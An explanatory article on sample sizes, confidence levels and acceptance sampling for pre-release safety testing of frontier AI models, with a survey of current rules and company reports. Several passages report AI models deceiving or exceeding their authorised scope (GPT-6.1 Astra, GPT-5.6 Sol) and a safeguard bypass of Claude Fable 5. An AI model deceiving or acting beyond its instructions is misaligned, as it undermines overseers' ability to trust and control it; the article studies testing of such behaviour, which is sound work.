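# Sample sizes and confidence levels for frontier AI safety tests before release

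## The numbers behind a release decision

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test each new model for dangerous behaviour before release. In one common kind of test, testers write requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building a weapon, send them to the model one at a time and count the harmful answers. The model passes if the count is low enough. A company can apply this rule to its own products, and a regulator can make it a condition of release.

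A test that finds no harmful answers can support the claim that they are probably rarer than some level, but no test, however long, can prove that the model will never give one. Somebody therefore has to decide how rare is rare enough, how sure to be, and how many requests to try. Factories, aviation authorities and drug regulators have made similar decisions for decades, and the basic arithmetic is the same for an AI model.

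### Trials and failures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a real test of this kind. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas and measured how often the response did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no further instructions, a failure rate of 5.33%. In the company's chat product, where standing instructions accompany every conversation, the share was 99.53%, a failure rate of 0.47%.

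Each request in such a test is a *trial*, meaning one independent test of the model. A trial can also be much larger, such as a long task or a whole red-teaming campaign, in which experts attack the model and adapt to its replies. Testers have to state the unit, because the count can't be interpreted without it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. Kaur also cites the documentation of an older model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 of the prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt from these figures, about 1.2%, but not a rate per response, although responses are what users receive.

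The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial ends in the harmful outcome the testers are looking for. It is a probability because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, by running each prompt 20 times with different random seeds and levels of randomness. A single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts.

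The failure rate also depends on who grades the answers and how, as well as on the model, its setting and the requests. Anthropic graded its test strictly. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Many responses like this counted as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have reported a lower failure rate for the same model.

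### Four linked numbers

A pass-or-fail safety test depends on four numbers. The *tolerable failure rate* is the highest failure rate at which the regulator would accept release. The *confidence level* is how often the test procedure would give a correct bound on the failure rate if testers repeated it many times. The other two are the number of trials and the maximum number of failures the model can have and still pass.

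The number of trials, the number of failures allowed, the tolerable failure rate and the confidence level are linked, so a regulator that sets any three can calculate the fourth. With 500 trials, a tolerable failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, a model can pass with at most one failure. If the regulator allows no failures, the same 500 trials can support either a higher confidence level of 99.3% at the 1% limit, or a stricter limit of about 0.6% at 95% confidence. A regulator that announces only the number of trials therefore hasn't specified what a pass would establish.

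The simplest case is the *zero-failure test*, which the model passes only if no trial fails. Its formula takes a few lines to derive. Write p for the tolerable failure rate, C for the confidence level and n for the number of trials, and imagine a model whose true failure rate is exactly p. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chances multiply, and the chance that it gets through all n is

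(1 − p)ⁿ

The regulator wants a model this bad to pass rarely, no more often than 1 − C of the time. At 95% confidence that is one time in twenty. A model with a still higher failure rate would pass less often, so the borderline model is the one to plan for. Setting the two quantities equal gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms of both sides brings n down from the exponent:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C)

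and dividing by ln(1 − p) leaves

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The calculated number of trials is rarely whole, so the tester rounds it up. For a tolerable failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials.

| Tolerable failure rate | Trials needed at 95% confidence, no failures allowed |
|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 59 |
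| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Going from 95% to 99% at the 1% limit increases the requirement from 299 trials to 459. The number of trials a safety test needs therefore depends mostly on how rare a failure it has to rule out. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for a limit of 1% but too few for 0.1%.

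### The rule of three

The same formula can be solved for p to find how high the failure rate could still be after n trials without a failure, which is the more common question in practice. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is very close to −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

This is the rule of three. It is usually traced to "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, though *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by T. A. Louis. Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans readable. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15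 of every 10,000 patients. The new one had been given to 167 patients, and none had reacted. The upper bound on its risk is therefore 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. An agent as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients more than three times out of four.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of either outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They recommended the approximation for samples above 30, but it is close even at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%.

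Comparing reports can be confusing because a 95% confidence level can refer to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the side of underestimating the danger. Some statisticians compute a two-sided interval instead. The University of York web page *single event*, for example, uses the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of 2.5%. That replaces the 3 with about 3.7, so 299 clean trials give a bound of 1.2% instead of 1%. Both methods are valid, but a rule that sets a 95% confidence level should also specify which one to use.

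Gray Swan, an outside tester, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and, by Anthropic's account, extracted useful information on none of them. If each query counts as one independent trial, the rule gives a failure rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence, for that attacker on queries of that type. This is useful to know, but much weaker than "none of 100" sounds. In the same document, Anthropic reports a 0% rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests, but gives neither a margin of error nor the number of prompts. Without the number of prompts, readers can't calculate an upper bound on that rate.

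### Two ways to be wrong

A test can pass an unacceptable model or reject an acceptable one. The names for the risks of these two errors come from factory inspection, where a buyer examines a sample of goods and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. *Consumer's risk* is the probability that an unacceptable product passes, and *producer's risk* is the probability that an acceptable product fails. For an AI model, the public bears the consumer's risk and the developer bears the producer's risk.

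The 299-trial test limits the consumer's risk to 5% for a model that fails once in 100 requests. The risk is higher if the test is shorter or the failure is rarer. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench suite. Such a model would probably have a clean run on AdvBench even if the regulator considered a 0.1% failure rate too high.

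The zero-failure test is also a problem for developers, because it often fails models that meet the regulator's standard. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the regulator's limit, fails the 299-trial test 78% of the time. At 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, it still fails about one time in four. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,800. Sampling plans that allow a few failures over a longer test fail fewer good models.

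Textbooks often call the two errors Type I and Type II, but it is clearer here to name each error after the party it harms, because which one counts as Type I depends on the starting assumption. In *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, the producer's risk is the Type I error because the starting assumption is that the batch is good. A safety regulator would more naturally assume that the model is unsafe until the test gives grounds to think otherwise, which makes the consumer's risk the Type I error.

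*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference, or confirms an equivalence, that really exists. A zero-failure test is meant to establish that a model's failure rate is below the limit, so its power is the chance that a model which meets the limit passes. This equals one minus the producer's risk, or about 74% for the model with a 0.1% failure rate. Power matters even more when testers compare two models. By Kaur's figures, 299 prompts are enough to bound one model's failure rate at 1%, but a test with 80% power to detect that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. In this example, showing that a model is safer than the last one takes about twelve times as many prompts per model as showing that it is safe enough.

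### What 95% confidence does not mean

A 95% confidence level means that, over many uses, the procedure gives a correct bound on the failure rate at least 95% of the time, provided that all its assumptions hold. A pass at that level does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe. The model's failure rate is either below the bound or above it, and the confidence level gives no probability for which. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes the general form of this misreading in its list of 25 common misinterpretations.

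A passing model's chance of being bad depends partly on how common bad models were before the test. Suppose a regulator runs the 299-trial test on 1,000 models. The good ones fail once in 10,000 requests and the bad ones slightly more than once in 100, so about 97% of the good models and 5% of the bad ones pass. If half of the 1,000 are bad, about 485 good models and 25 bad ones pass, and a model that has passed has about a 5% chance of being bad. If 950 are bad, about 49 good models and 47 bad ones pass, and that chance rises to about 49%, even though the test and its confidence level are the same.

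Getting from a test result to a probability of safety requires a *prior*, which states how likely each failure rate was before the test. Winkler and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the prior by returning to the contrast agent and supposing that doctors expected the new one to resemble the old, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, those doctors could put a 95% probability on a risk below 0.11%, far under the 1.8% given by the rule of three. Several priors meant to assume nothing are in common use, but they give very different answers when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should openly put what they know into the prior. That is good advice when an older product has a long record. With a new frontier model, the developer and the regulator may well disagree about the prior, which is a reason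 to set the pass mark in terms of confidence while remembering that a confidence level is not the probability that the model is safe.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the test requests resemble those the model will receive in use. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gives a similar caution about its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

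For these reasons, a test result usually needs other evidence alongside it. One way to combine the evidence is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case for an AI model, "no failures in 2,995 trials" would support one step of the argument. Other steps would have to explain why those trials resemble real use and what protects the public if the model fails anyway.

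## What current rules and company reports ask for

The main rules for frontier AI in Europe and the United States let developers choose all four numbers behind a safety test. Developers must have a testing method, describe it and, in some places, let outsiders check it. Their public reports give many failure rates but often omit the number of trials.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company can help show that it meets them by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which was drafted by groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The code sets out how signatories should test models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The tests must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which covers internal validity (the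 results are accurate for the test setting), external validity (they also hold outside it) and reproducibility (other people can get the same results).

The Code's glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" and measurements of statistical significance and power among its examples of how a company might show internal validity, but gives no figure for any of them. "Large enough" has no fixed meaning unless someone specifies a tolerable failure rate.

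The Code gives precise figures elsewhere. Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and the glossary defines one class of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Two of the Code's figures concern testing directly. An appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period, for most risks and methods, to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation. The same appendix governs how much time companies give outside evaluators. Companies must also send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help officials interpret the test, but five are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if all five are harmless, the upper bound on that rate at 95% confidence is about 45%.

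Companies that sign the Code also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, they normally define measurable tiers of model capability and use them, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They have to justify these criteria, but the Code allows them to express their estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so they can comply without stating a tolerable failure rate.

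Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Office could therefore find out how many trials a company ran, or run more itself. It could challenge even a company that had signed the Code, because the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the Code sets no number of trials, so an official who thought a sample too small would have to argue from the particular risk.

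### Advice from measurement institutes

US federal advice on testing is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and grades the answers. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to report a confidence interval or standard error with each score and to avoid claims broader than the test supports.

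This is good advice for a typical capability score, but a standard error can mislead when a model has no failures. The usual formula is

√(f(1 − f) / n)

where f is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. With no failures, f is zero and so is the standard error, whether the test had 10 trials or 10,000. A reader could easily take "0% ± 0" for certainty. An upper bound such as the rule of three avoids the problem, so a safety regulator that borrowed NIST's advice would need to ask for the bound specifically.

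The draft also distinguishes uncertainty caused by random variation in the model's answers from uncertainty caused by the choice of questions. Running the same question many times reduces the first but not the second. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, objects that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models and think repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Two models can have the same average score even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can find and fix consistent failures but can do much less about unpredictable ones.

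NIST published a further report, AI 800-3, in February 2026. In the announcement, *New Report*, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score describes only the benchmark's own questions or a wider population of similar ones, to disclose their statistical assumptions, and to calculate the uncertainty accordingly. NIST also tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this model often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it required extra assumptions. The number of trials a test needs therefore depends partly on how the evaluator plans to analyse the results.

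The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, published similar guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends a power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, and leaves evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget. It excludes several kinds of test, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of how likely it is to behave in a certain way. A tolerable failure rate matters most for those tests. The guidance mainly covers capability tests, where evaluators want to know how well a model performs and seldom need to show that an outcome is very rare.

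### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

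According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first in any state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028.

These rules require companies to publish and report information and to submit to audits. They don't set a minimum number of trials, a confidence level or a tolerable failure rate. If a company promises 100 trials, an auditor can check whether it ran them, but has no legal minimum for judging whether 100 is enough.

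### The argument over mandatory review

Developers can also submit models to the US government for testing before release, but the scheme is voluntary and they can leave it at any time. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for a compulsory review that could block a release, as already exists for medicines. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit that does the testing, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic work.

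Sexton also argues that the lack of a formal process has led to arbitrary decisions. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide after another company found one way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Nobody outside the government could tell how many failures, in how many attempts, would have been acceptable.

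Sexton's own list of drawbacks includes some of the best arguments against mandatory review. Developers release new models every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A government with the power to block models could also use it for political ends. Government-licensed private auditors might be quicker and more independent of politics, but the companies they audit would pay them, giving them a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create such auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. But, as Sexton points out, the bill would not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

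Ziosi and colleagues write that rules made too early can entrench methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. California has chosen to collect evidence first. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. He would instead make companies disclose, in a standard format, the value judgements behind their tests.

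A published pass mark would address some of these objections. It would leave less room for political interference, and a company could test its own model against it before applying, which should shorten the review. Sexton asks for a predictable process but lists no failure rate or confidence level among its requirements. Without them, an agency could be as unpredictable as the government was in June. Martino Lena's doubt applies more to a permanent number than to one the regulator revises as models change.

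### What companies publish

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave a harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine described how strongly failures were correlated across related prompts, which readers need to know to judge how many independent trials a test effectively contained. Kaur calls the review preliminary. The Claude 2 documentation, one of the nine, reports 4 failures in 328 prompts, which is enough to calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt.

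Some announcements from late 2026 have the same gap. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it described a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without its production safeguards, and the new model did so in 0% of cases. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. Even ten attempts without a failure would be good evidence of an improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would manage that only about once in 700 tries. But they would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the new model's failure rate. The announcement is therefore stronger evidence of a large improvement than of a low failure rate.

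A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, rejects general claims about a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) when they rest on measurements from mundane tasks. More trials of the same kind would not answer that criticism.

Companies often express their pass marks as levels of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate groups of tests for "High" and "Critical" capabilities in biology. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the outlet in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Because the company acted when its tests failed to exclude a danger, it placed the burden of proof on showing safety, as a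 cautious regulator would. The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves open how much evidence would have been enough.

Scoring rules also affect what a pass means. In its tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted a refusal by GPT-6 Astra as a success at the task. Martino Lena uses this as an example of a value judgement that looks like a technical detail. This scoring treats a model that refuses as able to do the task, so it risks overstating the danger in order to avoid missing it. A regulator comparing two companies' results would need to know whether both scored refusals this way.

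Kaur proposes a standard form with 22 entries, which a company would complete for each category of harm. The entries include the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, an upper bound, and the evidence threshold with the reasons for it. Kaur argues that companies already hold all the necessary data. That is plausible for the counts, but less so for some other entries, such as how often the test procedure would draw a harmful answer from an acceptable model. Kaur admits that this rate is hard to estimate, so a regulator could reasonably demand the counts first.

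### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

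OpenAI had already described parts of this bar. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, and its *Path to Astra* describes stronger "alignment training and thresholds" after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had thresholds and was willing to give up a planned release when a model missed them. However, the public explanation of the September decision, as Ray reports it, names types of behaviour but gives no failure rate, number of trials or pass mark. Outsiders can't tell from that explanation how narrowly GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, had to clear the same bar.

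### Outside evaluators

Outside testers can supply some of what company reports leave out, if they have enough time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its testers had about 15 working days between first access on 26 October and their final report on 13 November, according to the dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The EU Code's example of a testing period is at least 20 working days, although testers who reuse existing benchmarks may need less time.

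The model also changed during testing. SecureBio found that an early variant, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The testing clearly helped, but trials on the early variant do not count towards a statistical bound for the later one. The updated launch candidates arrived on 6 November, a week before the final report was due.

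Two companies have since given outsiders longer-term access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

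Such access remains a company's choice. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute only days before Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena also argues that additional experts will still grade models against standards the companies set. Even so, an evaluator inside the company could count the trials, ask about discarded runs, and confirm that staff chose the pass mark before they saw the results. Kaur recommends fixing decision criteria in advance for every safety evaluation, but readers of the published report alone can't check whether a company did so.

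## Acceptance sampling and its two error risks

Frontier AI companies seldom publish numerical pass marks, but buyers of factory goods have used them for about a century. A buyer who receives 10,000 fuses can't always test every one, because testing may take too long, cost too much, or destroy the fuses. The usual compromise is *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch, or *lot*, according to how many fail. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. The US military could not test-fire every bullet, but untested bullets might have failed in battle.

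Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad lots with as little inspection as possible. Their later tables, published with a full explanation in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), gave inspectors the number of items to test and the number of defects to allow. Dodge and Romig used the number of defects in a sample to decide what to do with the lot, not to estimate its quality.

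Dodge and Romig also said that every item in a lot should come from the same source and be made under the same conditions, and that the sample should be random. Sampling suits a buyer who can accept a few bad items, but they thought it might be the wrong choice if a characteristic is vital to the product and inspectors can check it on every item.

### Sampling plans and their curves

A simple sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The inspector tests n items and accepts the lot if no more than c of them fail.

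If each item has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the plan accepts the lot is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, c

Each term is the probability of exactly i failures. The factor pⁱ is the chance that i particular items fail, (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the chance that all the others pass, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i items fail. When c is 0, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, as in the zero-failure test. The calculation works for items from a steady process and, approximately, for any lot much larger than the sample. In a small lot, each item the inspector removes changes the share of bad items among the rest, so the exact formula differs.

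Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. The curve starts at 100% for a product that never fails and drops as the failure rate rises. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the buyer's limit and then fall straight to zero, but an inspector could achieve that only by testing every item. Larger samples, with a suitable acceptance number, bring the curve closer to the ideal.

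Buyers and suppliers usually choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve. The *acceptance quality limit*, or AQL, is a failure rate low enough that the plan should nearly always accept the product. The *rejectable quality level*, or RQL, is a failure rate high enough that the plan should seldom accept it. The producer's risk is then the chance that the plan rejects a product at the AQL, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts one at the RQL.

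AQL originally stood for "acceptable quality level", which sounded like permission to ship defects, and ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003) changed it to the present term. ASTM (2018), a standards body, defines the AQL as the worst tolerable average for a continuing series of lots. A safety regulator should set its own tolerable failure rate at the RQL, so that a model at that limit does not pass easily. The ASTM definition might lead it to use the AQL instead, but a plan can quite often accept products with failure rates well above the AQL.

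### Where the customary risks came from

The producer's risk is customarily 5% and the consumer's risk 10%. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* attributes these values to experience. Dodge and Romig likewise chose a consumer's risk of 10% because it was "found most useful in practice". They didn't derive it from the harm a bad lot would cause.

Nor did they fix the producer's risk in advance. Under their procedure, when a lot failed the sample test, inspectors checked every remaining item and replaced the bad ones. Rejecting a good lot therefore wasted labour, and Dodge and Romig looked for the plan that needed the least inspection overall. In one of their examples, the lots held 1,000 items, the buyer's limit was 3% defective and the factory's usual rate was 0.45%. These three plans all had a consumer's risk of 10%:

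| Items in sample | Defects allowed | Chance of rejecting a usual lot | Average items inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | Less than 0.1% | 325 |

The smallest sample led to the most inspection because it sent so many good lots for a full check. Dodge and Romig chose the sample of 170 because it minimised labour, and the producer's risk of 4.2% resulted from that choice.

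Both percentages are therefore negotiable. *Attribute Sampling Plans* suggests a consumer's risk below 10% when defective items are costly, and a producer's risk below 5% when rejecting good lots is costly. Telephone engineers found the 10% figure convenient for replaceable parts, and an AI regulator that copied it would be using a value from that setting.

### A plan for a model with a 0.1% failure rate

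Suppose a regulator tests AI models with harmful requests and counts each request as one trial. It wants at least a 95% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 0.1%, the acceptable quality level (AQL), and at most a 10% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1%, the rejectable quality level (RQL).

The regulator can find the shortest plan by starting with no failures allowed and working upwards. For each acceptance number, it finds the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk at or below 10%, then checks whether good models pass often enough.

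With no failures allowed, the test needs 230 trials, and a model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes only 79% of the time. With one failure allowed, the test needs 388 trials, and such a model passes 94.2% of the time, which just misses the target. With two failures allowed, the test needs 531 trials, and such a model passes 98.3% of the time, so this is the shortest plan that meets both requirements.

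The consumer's risk of the 531-trial plan is 9.97%. This is the sum of the chances that a model with a 1% failure rate has no failures (0.48%), exactly one (2.58%) or exactly two (6.91%).

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 230 trials, none allowed to fail | 388 trials, one allowed | 531 trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 42% | 50% |
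| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

All three plans give the public the same protection against a model that fails 1% of the time, though the 531-trial plan may look lenient because it lets a model give two dangerous answers and still pass. That plan, the longest, also gives the most protection against a model that fails 2% of the time. Its extra 301 trials mainly benefit the developer of a good model, whose chance of an undeserved rejection falls from 21% to under 2%.

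The longer plan also passes more of the models whose failure rates lie between the two limits. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, five times the AQL, has an even chance of passing. A regulator that does not want half of such models released has set the RQL too high and should choose a stricter plan.

### The military standard

The US Army published its own sampling tables in 1942. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the military combined them in 1950 with work by the Navy and Columbia University to make the standard MIL-STD-105A. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it, with minor changes, as ISO 2859 in 1974. Inspectors still use the current forms, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and ISO 2859-1.

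To use these standards, the buyer and the supplier agree on an AQL, then look up the lot size in a table to find the sample size and the acceptance number. The tables are designed for a long series of lots from one supplier and come with *switching rules* that change the plan according to the supplier's recent record.

The last military version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), has three grades of inspection. A supplier starts on normal inspection. If inspectors reject two out of five or fewer consecutive lots, the supplier moves to tightened inspection, which is harder to pass. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five consecutive lots are accepted. A supplier with ten accepted lots, very few defects and steady production can move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples. If inspectors reject five lots during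 one period of tightened inspection, they stop accepting lots under the standard until the supplier has corrected the problem.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a case with an AQL of 1% and lots of 151 to 280 items. Normal inspection tests 50 items per lot and tightened inspection tests 80, and both allow one failure. If a supplier's lots are 3% defective, normal inspection accepts about 56% of them and tightened inspection about 30%, so a supplier whose quality slips soon has many more lots rejected. A single fixed plan would need to test 233 items per lot to match the long-run performance of the two plans used together.

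In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, Brown and Rutemiller examined an earlier version of the standard, which Japanese manufacturers had criticised as too harsh on acceptable goods. They calculated what share of lots it would accept over the long run with an AQL of 0.4%. For the smallest lots, it accepted only 83% of those exactly at the AQL, and 40% of those with three times as many defects. For the largest lots, which have larger samples, the figures were 98% and 13%. Small samples therefore made the standard more likely both to reject acceptable lots and to accept bad ones.

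### Why the Pentagon stopped allowing failures

In 1986, the US Department of Defense began removing AQLs from its specifications. Richter and Lorber (1994) explain in *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* that a typical plan might accept a lot if the sample had three defects but reject it if the sample had four. Industry came to believe that the department would tolerate poor work, and the public and Congress thought it was willing to pay for defective goods. The department switched to zero-failure plans but gave so little guidance on them that many contractors and officials resorted to inspecting every item, at great expense.

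The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995) cancelled the standard and referred buyers to civilian ones such as Z1.4. The department's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) encourages suppliers to prevent defects by controlling their manufacturing and offers zero-failure sampling to those who can't yet show enough control.

Liuzza and Pap, two of the Army's quality specialists, defended the change in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans Improve Quality at the DOD*. They argued that a variation in a $5 part could disable a $5 million system, and that every defect an inspector finds should lead to some action. Under the new standard, if the sample contains a defect, the buyer withholds acceptance while the supplier takes the steps that the standard lists. The two may then negotiate, so the lot isn't automatically rejected. Liuzza and Pap conceded that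 plans that allow some defects in the sample are better at telling good lots from bad ones, and that a sample with no defects can't show that a lot meets the department's target of between 1 and 100 defects per million items.

An AI regulator would probably face the same political pressure, since few officials would want to defend a rule that lets a model pass after it has twice explained how to make a nerve agent. The regulator could allow two failures in the statistical test and separately require the developer to investigate each one. This would keep the lower producer's risk of the 531-trial plan without treating a dangerous answer as normal. Any fix that changed the model would require new trials.

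### Deciding as the results come in

Inspectors can often decide before testing a full sample, for example by dividing it in two. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a plan that tests a single sample of 134 items and allows three failures with a plan that starts with 88 items. In the second plan, the inspector accepts the lot if no more than one of the 88 fails and rejects it if four or more fail. Otherwise, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the lot if total failures across both samples are no more than four. The two plans have nearly the same risks, but when 1% of the items in a lot of 1,000 are defective, the two-stage plan needs about 106 tests on average.

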